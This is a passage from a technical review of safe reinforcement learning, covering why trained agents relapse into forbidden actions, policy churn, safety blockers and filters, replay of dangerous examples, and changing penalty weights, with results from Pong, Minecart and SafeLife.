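Saunders and colleagues do not explain why the agent did worse without randomness, but the timing of the penalties may be the reason. Suppose the probability of the forbidden action has risen to 5%. An agent that samples actions according to their probabilities will soon try it and receive a penalty, which lowers the probability again. An agent that always takes its most probable action won't try the forbidden one until it has become the most probable, and by then it will try it every time. A3C also relies on random choices to explore, so removing them may have disturbed its training in other ways.

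Saunders and colleagues also found that after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability of the forbidden action kept moving between about 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. At 10⁻⁹, the agent would practically never enter the zone. The attempts come from the peaks, which can be very rare. If the probability were 0.3 on just one frame in 30,000 and negligible on the rest, the agent would still make one attempt per 100,000 frames on average.

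### Slow forgetting or rapid fluctuation?

The test shows that continued updating causes most of the relapses. Saunders and colleagues attribute them to catastrophic forgetting, with the agent having to repeat the catastrophe from time to time to relearn how bad it is. That is plausible, but setting the learning rate to zero stops every effect of further updates, so the test can't distinguish slow forgetting from other effects.

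The agent's preferences might instead fluctuate between updates, making the forbidden action briefly likely and then unlikely again, without any gradual loss. Training also included a small bonus for unpredictable action choices, which tends to make rare actions more likely. The bonus was at most a few hundredths of a point per step, far too little to justify entering the zone, but switching off learning also removed its effect.

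In deep reinforcement learning, a network's preferred actions often change rapidly during training. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. In a typical deep Q-network playing Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10% of states. They had asked more than 50 practitioners, including three of the deep Q-network's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the agent's play was arguably perfect, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states.

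Most of these changes do no harm. When the ball is far away, it hardly matters whether the paddle moves up or down. In Catch, a small game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, Schaul and colleagues found that changes late in training were concentrated in states where the choice made no difference, and that the critical choices changed less and less often.

Despite this, churn could still explain the relapses in Pong. The Catch agent took a random action 10% of the time, so it kept seeing what happened when it chose wrongly. The Pong agent almost never tried the forbidden action, so it got much less feedback to reinforce its preference for avoiding it.

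Another experiment by Schaul and colleagues suggests how churn and forgetting could work together. They froze a well-trained network and kept training a copy of it on data from the original. The copy never acted, so its own mistakes never appeared in the data. Earlier researchers had found that such copies can become unstable and even collapse. Schaul and colleagues found that the copy's preferred actions kept changing at a high rate even though the original was frozen, and they suggest that churn partly explains the instability. In Pong, churn could make the forbidden action more likely by accident, while successful avoidance removed the signal that would correct it.

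Their main experiments used value-based agents, whereas A3C learns action probabilities directly. But in a preliminary experiment, a related actor-critic agent (one that learns both a policy and a value function) showed similar levels of churn, and the churn fell to zero as the learning rate did. If churn caused the attempts, turning learning off would therefore reduce them, as Saunders and colleagues observed.

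If avoidance erodes slowly, the policy should differ more from the starting policy after 100 updates than after 20, whereas if the policy only fluctuates, the difference should level off. Schaul and colleagues found that the policy of a second value-based agent generally differed little more from the starting policy after 100 updates than after 20. In some games, though, the change in their deep Q-network was more cumulative.

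The same measurement would be easy to make at the edge of the forbidden zone. A researcher could save the network after every update, show each copy the same set of frames from just above the zone, and plot the probability of the forbidden action. Saunders and colleagues report only the range of this probability, so it could have climbed slowly over thousands of updates or jumped within a few.

### Reducing churn without stopping learning

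Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, define churn as the change in a network's output for inputs outside the batch it is training on. They found churn in several kinds of agent, including PPO. PPO is supposed to limit how much the policy changes in one round of training, but it applies the limit only to states in the current batch. The policy can change by more than this limit in other states, including ones it trained on earlier.

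Their remedy, CHAIN, draws a second batch of states during each update and penalises changes in the network's output for those states. It reduced churn and usually improved performance. On a simulated four-legged walking task, for example, CHAIN raised the average return of a PPO agent with an enlarged network from about 3,000 to 4,900.

In *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to agents that learn a sequence of tasks. Churn grew as these agents lost their ability to learn new tasks, and reducing it improved performance across 24 environments. Agents can therefore keep learning with less churn. But Tang and colleagues scored each agent on its current task, so these results do not show whether it remembered earlier ones.

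CHAIN may protect avoidance less well than it protects ordinary performance. The second batch comes from the agent's own experience, so it rarely includes states that the agent no longer visits. CHAIN also compares the network with its version from one update earlier, so it would heavily penalize a sudden jump in the probability of the forbidden action but barely penalize the same rise spread over thousands of updates. CHAIN would probably do less to prevent the relapses in Pong if they came from slow forgetting than if they came from fluctuation.

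### Freezing the policy or keeping the blocker

The table suggests the simplest remedy, which is to stop learning once the agent behaves well and always take the most probable action. The frozen agent made no attempts. But freezing preserves whatever policy the agent has at that moment. If the probability of the forbidden action is near a peak, the agent will keep that preference permanently, so a designer should test the frozen copy at the edge of the zone before relying on it.

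A frozen agent also cannot adapt to a new opponent or a new reward. Gradually reducing the learning rate takes away the same ability more slowly. Even partly suppressing change can hurt learning. Sanati and colleagues found that networks learning a simple regression task trained fastest with an intermediate amount of forgetting. Schaul and colleagues found that churn helps agents explore. When they made agents act from an older copy of the network, performance sometimes fell, and when they also removed deliberate random exploration, it often collapsed.

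Keeping the blocker lets the agent continue to learn. The blocker in Pong had finished training, so later updates to the agent could not change it. It also worked for agents it had not been trained on, including a deep Q-network and A3C agents with different designs. One of the A3C agents had previously been rewarded for entering the zone. The blocker stopped every attempt to enter the zone, and all of these agents still mastered the game. In Road Runner, a harder game, blocking reduced catastrophes but did not prevent them all.

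The blocker prevents catastrophes without making the agent remember to avoid them. The agent in Pong kept attempting the forbidden action even after hours without a catastrophe, so catastrophes would have begun if a designer had taken that record as a reason to remove the blocker. The blocker also has to act in time, and Saunders and colleagues used only dangers that the agent could escape at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to block, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier.

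Later work on safety filters, which similarly override unsafe actions, treats this division of labour as an advantage. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind an ideal filter can reach the best performance that safety allows, even without any information about the filter. An ideal filter prevents every violation and intervenes no more than necessary. The paper also cites earlier findings that a policy trained without information about its filter may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. The proof therefore applies to the agent and filter together, and the agent may still be unsafe without the filter.

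A filter that continues to learn can also forget. *FAITH* (2026) describes a system that trains the filter separately from the agent's policy, using a replay buffer that retains earlier unsafe and near-unsafe experience. This design is meant to keep the filter recognising danger as the agent's behaviour changes.

### The cost of labelling rare dangers

Someone has to show the blocker what danger looks like, and an agent that avoids danger produces few examples. Saunders and colleagues calculate the human time required as

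human time = time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent an average of 0.8 seconds per frame, and the blocker learned from 120 catastrophes. A new agent attempted a catastrophe about every 166 frames, so collecting 120 took about 4.4 hours. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and attempted a catastrophe only about once every 100,000 frames. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching.

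Labeling dangers therefore takes much less human time while the agent is still bad at avoiding them. Early labeling is impossible when the dangers appear only late in a task. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms and can die by walking off ledges. They estimate that an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, which would take a person at least a year to oversee. An agent that learns faster would reach those rooms sooner, but it would also learn to avoid the ledges sooner, so it would provide fewer examples to label.

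They suggest using an agent that deliberately seeks out catastrophes, perhaps after practising in a simulation, and calling on a person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar place. The second option needs a detector that never misses a new danger, which is close to the problem the blocker was supposed to solve.

If a model of the environment is available, software can calculate which actions are too risky without anyone labelling examples. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a grid world where an agent can slip into lava. Agents with this protection committed few violations, while an unprotected agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing them throughout training. The experiment did not include a test with learning switched off, so it does not establish whether the unprotected agent forgot about the lava or never learned to avoid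 it reliably.

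## Storing examples of danger: a forgotten obstacle and replayed crashes

Forgetting can also affect a network that identifies which states carry a penalty. Peng and Billard (2024) call this constraint forgetting in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*. To counter it, they store examples of forbidden states and keep training the network on them.

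### Learning the penalty from demonstrations

Peng and Billard want robots to respect unwritten rules, such as how much distance a careful driver keeps from other cars. The designer supplies an ordinary reward (e.g. for reaching a target quickly) and demonstrations by an expert who never breaks the rules. The algorithm has to infer which states the expert was avoiding.

It does this by comparing the expert with an agent that pursues the reward. If the agent earns more reward than the expert from the same starting point, it has probably passed through forbidden states, but the comparison doesn't identify them. The algorithm trains a constraint network to output 1 for states from the demonstrations and 0 for states from the agent's high-reward routes. Harmless states tend to occur in both sets, so their scores fall in between. Forbidden states occur only on the agent's routes, so their scores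 approach 0. The algorithm treats every state that scores below a threshold as forbidden and penalizes the agent for entering one.

Taken literally, the paper's penalty term would penalize the agent for obeying, because its indicator is 1 for permitted states and 0 for forbidden ones. The surrounding text makes clear that the penalty is meant for forbidden states, and Peng and Billard's follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024), defines the indicator the other way round.

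Training alternates between the two networks. The agent trains for a while against the current penalty, and then its new routes help update the constraint network.

### How the obstacle becomes permitted again

Peng and Billard illustrate the problem with a robot that has to get past a rectangular obstacle. A wall the robot already knows about blocks the left side, so the expert goes around the right.

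In the first iteration, the agent cuts through the left part of the obstacle, and the constraint network learns that this part is forbidden. In the second, the agent's routes no longer pass through the left part. If the constraint network trains only on these new routes, nothing keeps its scores for the left part low, and noise or approximation error can push them back above the threshold. By the third iteration, the agent's route almost coincides with the expert's, so the network receives nearly the same states with both labels. Peng and Billard expect these conflicting updates to affect the rest of the map more or less at random.

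Once the constraint network classifies the left part as permitted, the penalty there disappears, so the agent's reward changes even though the rule, the penalty weight and the demonstrations stay the same. If the agent then drives through the obstacle, it has rationally unlearned avoidance because the constraint network forgot the obstacle. Protecting the agent's own memory would at best delay the shortcut, because every new round of training would reward the agent for driving through.

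Peng and Billard show this in a run of MECL, an earlier method that discards the agent's old routes after each iteration. By iteration 18, MECL had identified most of the obstacle. By iteration 26, the agent was driving close to the expert's route, and MECL was again treating part of the obstacle as permitted. By iteration 30, the agent had shifted to the left and was violating the true constraint.

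The problem does not arise in a grid world where the algorithm adds forbidden squares to a list one at a time and never removes them.

### Constraint memory replay

Peng and Billard's remedy, constraint memory replay, adds a few steps to each iteration:

1. The algorithm takes all the states on the agent's latest routes that the constraint network judges forbidden.
2. It ranks them by score, with the lowest, and so most confidently forbidden, first.
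3. It saves a fixed fraction from the top of the ranking. The settings listed for two of the tasks save half.
4. In every later iteration, the constraint network trains on the saved states as well as the new routes, with the label 0 for both.

Storing whole routes would be simpler, but they include harmless states, and training on those repeatedly could make the forbidden area too large.

The memory matters more because the algorithm discards routes that earn no more than the demonstrations, to stop a badly trained agent from corrupting the constraint network. Once the agent stops breaking the rules, few of its routes should pass this filter, and the memory may then be the only source of forbidden examples.

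Peng and Billard tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Point-Circle, a robot earns reward for following a circle of radius 10 but has to stay between two walls, each 6 units from the centre. Point-Obstacle resembles the example above. Ant-Wall replaces the point robot with a four-legged one. To measure the accuracy of the learned constraint, they sampled points and counted those marked as forbidden and those truly forbidden. The score is the number of points in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so a perfect constraint scores 1. They also measured how often the agent violated the true constraint.

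The results are given as learning curves averaged over five runs, without a table of final values. The full method beat MECL on both measures, but the two differ in more than the memory, so comparing Peng and Billard's method with and without the memory is a better test of its effect. In Point-Obstacle, accuracy without the memory dropped at around 2 million steps and again at around 6 million. Adding the memory clearly improved accuracy but reduced violations by less. Peng and Billard attribute this to the agent often visiting states near the edge of the forbidden area, which the network therefore rarely forgets. Forgetting the interior does little harm while the agent keeps going round the area, but it could matter a great deal if a new target made the route through the middle attractive.

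In the follow-up, Peng and Billard store every state they consider reliably forbidden, usually because it lies more than a set distance from every demonstration. When a robot arm had to infer a speed limit, the learned constraint scored 0.87 for accuracy and the arm broke the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 0.77 and 28.1% for MECL. They did not repeat the test without the stored states.

The learned constraints can also be too broad. In a three-dimensional reaching task, one version of the follow-up method identified 94% of the forbidden states, but only 48% of the states it marked as forbidden were. A permanent memory could contribute to this, since a harmless state stored by mistake stays in the training data. Sparse demonstrations could also explain it, because the expert leaves much of the permitted space unvisited.

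### Restarting episodes that ended in a crash

On-policy methods such as PPO need experience generated by the current policy, so they can't train directly on stored crashes. But the algorithm can store the situation that led to a crash and put the agent back into it.

*Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* tested this on a simulated car. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a target and -1 for hitting a boundary or another vehicle. It still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of steps, which the paper tentatively attributes to forgetting. Whenever an episode ended in a negative reward, the algorithm saved the episode's starting state, and each new episode had a fixed probability of beginning from one of these saved states.

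The restarts visibly changed the value function, but the agent's greater caution did not raise its average reward. The agents in this task reached at best about 0.7 out of a possible 1.0. The agent could still have become safer without its average changing. For example, if we ignore smaller penalties, an agent that reaches the target in 83% of episodes and crashes in 13% averages 0.70, and so does one that reaches it in 78% and crashes in 8%.

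The implementation, which the paper calls naive, also had a weakness that may explain the result. The algorithm saved the start of the episode, which could be long before the crash, and the other vehicle moved at random, so a restart may often not have brought the agent back to the danger.

*Self-ReSET* (2026) stores situations closer to the failure, for language models. During training, a separate guard model monitors the language model's written reasoning. If the guard flags two consecutive positions as unsafe, the algorithm saves the unsafe opening part of the reasoning so that the language model can learn to recover from it. The examples come from the current policy, so they change as its failures change.

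Restarts let the agent experience the current consequences of its actions under the current reward. But they require an environment that can return to a saved state, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a physical robot.

### What to keep when the buffer is full

An off-policy agent can train on old experience, but its designers have to decide what to discard. In *The importance of experience replay database composition in deep reinforcement learning* (2015), de Bruin, Kober and colleagues stress the value of negative experiences far from the best policy, and show that training can fail when the stored experiences cover too narrow a range. In *Improved Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Through Distribution-based Experience Retention* (2016), they therefore keep the training data somewhere between the states and actions the current policy visits and an even spread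 over all possible ones.

How much old data helps depends on the task. *Experience Selection in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control* (de Bruin, Kober and colleagues, 2018) compared two tasks that look similar. In one, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it. An agent whose buffer held only the latest 50 episodes could swing the pendulum up in both directions after 100 episodes. It then settled on one direction, and by episode 390 it had forgotten how to use the other. When its preferred direction later switched several times, training became unstable, and by episode 507 it could no longer balance the pendulum at all. Keeping all the experience largely prevented this.

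In the other task, the agent used four electromagnets to position a steel ball, and it did better when trained only on recent data. A network trained on all the data did worse than a small one trained on recent experience, even when it had over 40 times as many parameters. De Bruin and colleagues suggest that this task needs very precise estimates for the states the agent actually visits, and that fitting old data interferes with this. When the agent had to make decisions four times as often, the ranking reversed and the recent-data buffer did worst.

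Reservoir sampling gives every past experience an equal chance of being in the buffer. On the pendulum, it worked as well as keeping everything while storing only 10,000 steps. But it does not protect rare events. If an agent has crashed ten times in 100 million steps and its buffer holds one million steps, each crash has a 1% chance of still being there, so the buffer will probably contain none of them.

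A buffer that keeps the most surprising experiences, meaning those the agent predicts worst, can still lose its examples of crashes. Once the agent has learned to predict a crash accurately, the record of it is no longer surprising, and the buffer can discard it. De Bruin and colleagues point out that the agent can't recover the record if its predictions later get worse. Even if the record stays in the buffer, the algorithm updates the record's surprise score only when replaying it, so the score can stay low while the agent's prediction becomes less accurate.

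### Which examples to replay, and how often

Lipton and colleagues found that replaying catastrophes more often did not help, perhaps because the mistakes that led to them happened earlier. Designers can also store the steps before each failure, but they have to decide how far back to go.

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a simulated four-legged robot with a network that predicts whether the robot will fall within a set time. Of the time limits they compared, half a second (25 steps) worked best. Shorter limits gave too little warning. At 50 steps, the predictions became harder to learn and often too cautious, which led to unnecessary corrections and lower rewards.

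Like intrinsic fear, Ju and colleagues' method stores safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draws a fixed proportion of each training batch from each, so that the safety network does not forget earlier kinds of fall. The safety network can use this old data even though PPO, the algorithm that trains the robot's policy, is on-policy. The complete system withstood disturbances better than PPO alone or PPO with a filter that looked only one step ahead. Ju and colleagues did not test the separate buffers on their own, so it is unknown how much the buffers contributed to the improvement.

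*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) uses the same technique for the opposite problem, a shortage of successes. Its robots succeed in only 2–5% of early attempts, so 20% of each batch comes from a separate buffer of successes. The paper notes that this biases the agent towards states where it has seen success, as intended. *Diversity-Aware Experience Replay via Statistical Leverage Scores* (2026) instead uses the geometry of the stored data to decide what to replay, so that thousands of near-identical steps do not crowd out failed grasps and other rare events. However, rare events are not always dangerous, and no sampling rule can recover a failure that the buffer has already overwritten.

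Replaying failures more often can also make the agent overestimate how likely they are, just as balanced batches can inflate a fear model's scores. Suppose an action at the edge of a cliff earns a reward of +1 in 99% of cases and −10 in the other 1%, when the agent slips. Its true average value is 0.89. If slips make up half of the training examples for that action, the agent learns a value of −4.5 and wrongly avoids the action.

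Importance sampling corrects this by giving over-represented examples less weight. Here, each slip would count 0.02 times and each safe outcome 1.98 times, which restores the average to 0.89. But reducing the weight of the slips also removes most of the extra influence that replaying them was meant to provide. De Bruin and colleagues found that the full correction severely hurt performance on a noisy version of the pendulum task, where the agent needed the old examples.

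They also explain that an off-policy agent like theirs can train more often on some states than others without correction, as long as the examples accurately show what follows each action. A designer can therefore replay the cliff edge more often without distorting the odds of a slip, if the replayed examples include the safe outcomes there as well as the slips. This precaution is unnecessary when an action always has the same outcome.

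### When stored labels and rewards go out of date

The correct label for a stored example may change later. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraints inferred from safe demonstrations mark the states from which failure is inevitable, as well as those where it has already happened. The states from which failure is inevitable depend on how the robot moves. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and 50 metres if a wet road halves its braking. If the car is 30 metres from a wall at that speed, a "safe" label that was correct on the dry road would be wrong on the wet one.

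Ju and colleagues' labels also depend on the robot's policy at the time. A robot that stumbled and fell early in training might later learn to recover from the same stumble, but the old example would still be labeled unsafe.

Stored rewards go out of date when designers change the penalty. In the earlier cliff-edge example, with a task reward of 2 and a penalty weight of 12, the stored reward for advancing is −10. If the designers raise the weight to 20, the correct reward becomes −18. With nine old records of the edge for every new one, the average reward in the data is −10.8, so the agent learns only a small part of the increase. More training may not help much, because an agent that avoids the edge adds few new records of it. A protected memory of crashes makes the problem worse, because the old records are never deleted.

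The remedy is to store the task reward and the violation separately and combine them only when the agent trains. Each old record then gives a reward of 2 − 20 × 1 = −18, and the agent doesn't have to fall again. If the designers change what counts as a violation, the algorithm also has to re-examine the stored states. It can do this only if the records contain the relevant information, and a robot's joint angles, for example, can't show whether it was standing too close to a vase.

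Recomputing rewards is riskier when a network supplies the penalty. Peng and Billard's agent learns with PPO, so it has no old rewards to recompute. But suppose an off-policy agent faced the same obstacle and recomputed the rewards in its buffer after the constraint network had forgotten the obstacle's left part. Old records that correctly showed a penalty there would now show none, and the agent would learn that the way through was clear. Keeping the old rewards would preserve its avoidance, but would also do so if someone had really removed the obstacle. Before recomputing, designers can run the updated network on a fixed set of states whose status they have checked themselves, to find out whether the rule changed or the network forgot it.

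## Penalty weights changed by schedule or on request

Designers often change a penalty weight on purpose. They may do so when a robot moves from an empty warehouse to one with people in it, or they may phase a penalty in during training because an agent penalized for everything at the start learns to do nothing. The agent then has to change its behaviour, and sometimes change it back.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that earns 3 more in reward than the long way but carries a 10% risk of an accident. With a penalty of 50 per accident, the shortcut is worth 3 − 0.1 × 50 = −2 compared with the long way, so the robot should avoid it. If the designers cut the penalty to 10, the shortcut is worth 3 − 0.1 × 10 = +2, so the robot should take it. It is harder to say what the robot will do when they restore the penalty to 50.

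If a robot stores only one overall value for the shortcut, that value is still +2. The robot will keep taking the shortcut until it has an accident, on average at the tenth attempt. With a step size of 0.1, the accident's reward of 3 − 50 = −47 lowers the estimate from +2 to −2.9, and the robot goes back to the long way. A robot that stores the gain and the risk separately can calculate the new value of −2 immediately, without an accident.

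Separate estimates help only if they stay accurate. While the penalty is 50, the robot avoids the shortcut and gets no new evidence about the risk. If other training lowers its estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%, the shortcut appears to be worth +0.5, and the robot starts taking it even though the penalty is still 50. While the penalty is 10, the robot sees plenty of accidents but stops practising the long way. To avoid the shortcut again, it needs to remember how to take the long way as well as how risky the shortcut is.

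### A mine cart and its changing prices

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) studied agents whose reward weights change during training. In its Minecart task, the agent steers a cart from a base to one of five mines, digs up two kinds of ore and brings them back to sell. The agent sees only images of the scene. Each step uses a little fuel, accelerating uses more, and digging uses more still.

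At each step, the environment returns three numbers, one for each of the two ores sold and one for the fuel burned. The weights act as prices that combine these numbers into one reward, so the price of fuel is a penalty weight. Depending on the prices, one of seven policies is best. If fuel is expensive enough, the cart should collect nothing. Otherwise it should go to one of three mines, driving quickly when fuel is cheap and slowly when it is not.

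In one version of the experiment, the weights jumped to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved gradually to a new random target over ten episodes, then began moving towards another. Abels and colleagues measured regret, which is the best return possible at the current weights minus the return the agent got.

The simplest agent was a deep Q-network that trained only on the current prices and did not receive them as input. Such a network can hold only one policy at a time. If it learns to drive slowly while fuel is expensive, it has to overwrite that policy when fuel becomes cheap, and relearn it when the price rises again.

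An ordinary replay buffer makes relearning harder. An agent that has mined only the first ore for a long time fills its buffer with trips to that ore's mine. If the second ore then becomes valuable, the buffer may contain few or no examples of selling it, so the agent can learn almost nothing from the old data about the policy it now needs, even if that data is accurate.

### Weights as an input and a diverse buffer

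The first remedy is a conditioned network, which receives the current weights along with the image. For each action, it estimates ore and fuel separately, then combines the two estimates using those weights.

The network needs the weights as input because, in a task with many steps, the fuel an agent will burn depends on its later actions, which depend on the weight given to fuel. Abels and colleagues also tried learning the best possible value for each objective separately and adding these up using the current weights, but this did far worse than the simplest agent. No policy can achieve all of these values at once, because the cart has to drive to a mine to get the best ore value and stay put to get the best fuel value.

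The conditioned network trains on each example twice, once with the current weights and once with weights picked at random from those used earlier. Training with the current weights helps it adapt quickly, while training with earlier weights keeps correcting its estimates for them, including those that would apply if a penalty were restored.

The second remedy, diverse experience replay, reserves half of the buffer for old episodes chosen for variety. When an episode leaves the ordinary half, the algorithm compares its totals of ore and fuel with those of the episodes in the diverse half, and drops the episodes with the most similar totals. It keeps or drops whole episodes because the agent learns little from a sale at the base without the drive and the digging that led to it. A rule from de Bruin and colleagues that selects single steps by how exploratory the action was did much worse here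 than an ordinary buffer.

The table gives the average regret per episode over the last 250,000 steps, from ten runs of each version.

| Agent | Sudden changes, ordinary buffer | Sudden changes, diverse buffer | Gradual changes, ordinary buffer | Gradual changes, diverse buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network without weights as input | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.258 | 0.319 |
| Separate networks stored for different weights | 0.139 | 0.063 | 0.670 | 0.709 |
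| Conditioned network, trained on current weights only | 0.316 | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.071 |
| Conditioned network, trained on random past weights only | 0.218 | 0.102 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Conditioned network, trained on both | 0.184 | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.064 |

When the weights changed suddenly, the two remedies together cut regret by 75%, from 0.275 to 0.068. Giving the network the weights as input did not help by itself. The conditioned network did worse than the network without that input when it was trained only on the current weights with an ordinary buffer. All its policies share parameters, so 50,000 steps of training on one set of weights can make its estimates for other weights less accurate.

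The same network did very well when prices kept changing. No set of prices lasted long enough for the network to forget the others, and the ordinary buffer already held a mix of trips. The network settled on one policy and used it at all prices.

Storing a separate network for each useful policy protects old policies completely, and after sudden changes it worked about as well as the conditioned network. It failed under gradual changes because no network trained long enough to learn accurate values. The algorithm chose between networks by their predicted returns, so it often kept an old network whose predictions were too high and discarded a better new one.

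These results are good evidence that agents can keep several policies ready for different weights, but weaker evidence about whether they remember to avoid danger. Both forgetting and slow learning of new policies raise regret, and Minecart has no catastrophic outcomes. The cart burns fuel whenever it runs, so the agent always gets some data about the fuel penalty, whereas a robot that avoids a cliff gets none about falling.

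A diverse buffer would probably keep some crashes if the designers recorded violations as a separate objective, since an episode with a crash would have unusual totals. But falls from two different cliffs could have identical totals, and the algorithm might then discard the only example of one of them. Abels and colleagues also mention comparing episodes by their images, which might distinguish the two cliffs.

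### When relabelling hides the penalty

Because a conditioned network can train on any weights, designers can also relabel old experience with weights that were not in use when it was collected. Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) reported in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that relabeling raised a simulated humanoid's average return across different weights from 323 to 1,613.

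*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026), a broader test later in the year, found that one common form of relabelling usually does harm when it has any effect. This form replaces the weights the agent was given with the trade-off it actually achieved. It worsened results in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task and improved them in one.

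Part of the trouble comes from a formula that ignores penalties. It sets negative totals to zero and then scales the rest to add up to 1. If a robot earns 4 for moving forward and −2 for energy use, the formula turns (4, −2) into (4, 0) and then (1, 0), so the relabelled example trains the agent as if energy didn't matter. A penalty for accidents is never positive either, so it would always get a weight of zero. Rescaling each objective to its own range removed most of the harm.

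The remaining harm came from a loss of variety in the trade-offs used for training. A hopping robot that keeps falling over achieves much the same poor trade-off each time, so relabelling repeatedly trains it on that trade-off. Bonin and colleagues measured the share of possible weights at which an agent got less than 90% of the value achieved without relabelling. Mixing 25% of the achieved trade-off with 75% of the original weights cut this share from 69% to 6% and brought 16 of the 19 harmed combinations back to normal.

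They also found that changing the buffer's size and its rules for discarding data did no harm. Their agents practised with many different weights throughout training, so this finding need not conflict with the Minecart results. Such training is closer to the gradual price changes, where a diverse buffer also made little difference.

Some systems let the user choose a limit on total cost instead of a penalty weight. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a policy trained for one limit performs poorly when the limit changes after deployment. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a single policy that can meet several limits, depending on the target return it is given. Both methods learn from a fixed set of recorded data, so an agent's caution can't remove dangerous examples during training,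 though the data must contain enough of them to begin with.

### SafeLife's rising penalty

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) started with a low penalty and slowly raised it to a maximum during training. SafeLife is a grid world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing unwanted ones. Careless moves can destroy fragile green patterns that don't affect its score.

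The penalty applied to every cell that differed from its starting state, except the agent and its goals. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with different maximum penalties and tested them on 100 fixed levels for each kind of task, ten times per level. The table shows the results on levels where nothing moved by itself. Both measures are fractions of the maximum possible.

| Maximum penalty per cell | Building: task completed | Building: damage to green patterns | Removing: task completed | Removing: damage to green patterns |
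|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

A maximum penalty of 1 reduced the damage but modestly lowered performance. Higher penalties made the agents safer mainly by making them do less, and many episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

The penalty worked badly on levels with cells that generate new life at random, because it also counted changes the agent had not caused. With a maximum penalty of 0.5, agents on the removal task disrupted these random patterns about ten times as much as agents with no penalty, because clearing new growth brought the board closer to its starting state. On a navigation task, a penalty of only 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% without reducing damage to the green patterns.

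Wainwright and Eckersley did not measure forgetting. An agent that built less under a high penalty might have lost the skill, or might have kept it and correctly decided that building was no longer worth the damage. Lowering the penalty again and measuring how quickly the agent resumed building would help separate these explanations. The experiment also doesn't show whether raising the penalty slowly was better than applying it in full from the start, because the penalty rose during training for every penalized agent.

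### Robots that learn the task first

Rising penalties are common in robotics. *Versatile Loco-Manipulation through Flexible Interlimb Coordination* (2025) describes legged robots whose penalties for undesirable movement start at zero and rise linearly over the first 10,000 training steps. In *GeCCo* (2025), penalties grow as a legged robot reaches harder levels. Lipton and colleagues also phased in the fear factor.

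A schedule can also remove a penalty during training. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) penalizes a humanoid for lifting both feet at once while it learns to walk under tilted gravity, then removes the penalty as that stage ends. The ordinary walking reward stays on throughout.

With a rising penalty, the early behaviour at risk is the task skill. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, tested whether it survives. Their agents first trained on the task reward alone. Once progress levelled off, the algorithm gradually brought in a second group of rewards for behaviour such as smooth, low-effort movement:

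reward = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

The weight w rose from 0 to its target over 200,000 steps. The algorithm recomputed stored rewards at the current weight.

On four simulated robot-arm tasks with a target weight of 0.25, agents trained in two stages succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for agents given the full reward from the start. The skill learned in the first stage survived at this weight but weakened at 0.5, and at 0.75 success fell to nearly zero with either method.

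That collapse may have been rational. Suppose that moving an object earns 1 for the task and −0.5 for behaviour, and that standing still earns 0 for both. If behaviour has a weight of 0.25 and the task 0.75, moving the object is worth 0.625. If the weights are swapped, it is worth −0.125, so the robot should stand still. To check for forgetting, a researcher could save the policy from the end of the first stage and score it under the final reward. If the saved policy scores higher than the later one, the robot has lost useful behaviour during training.

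An earlier version of the work, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, contains more direct signs that agents lost learned behavior. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that some successful first-stage policies got worse in the second stage. Some agents also temporarily unlearned how to swing up a pole on a cart, but this happened well after the switch, and the researchers attribute it to general training instability.

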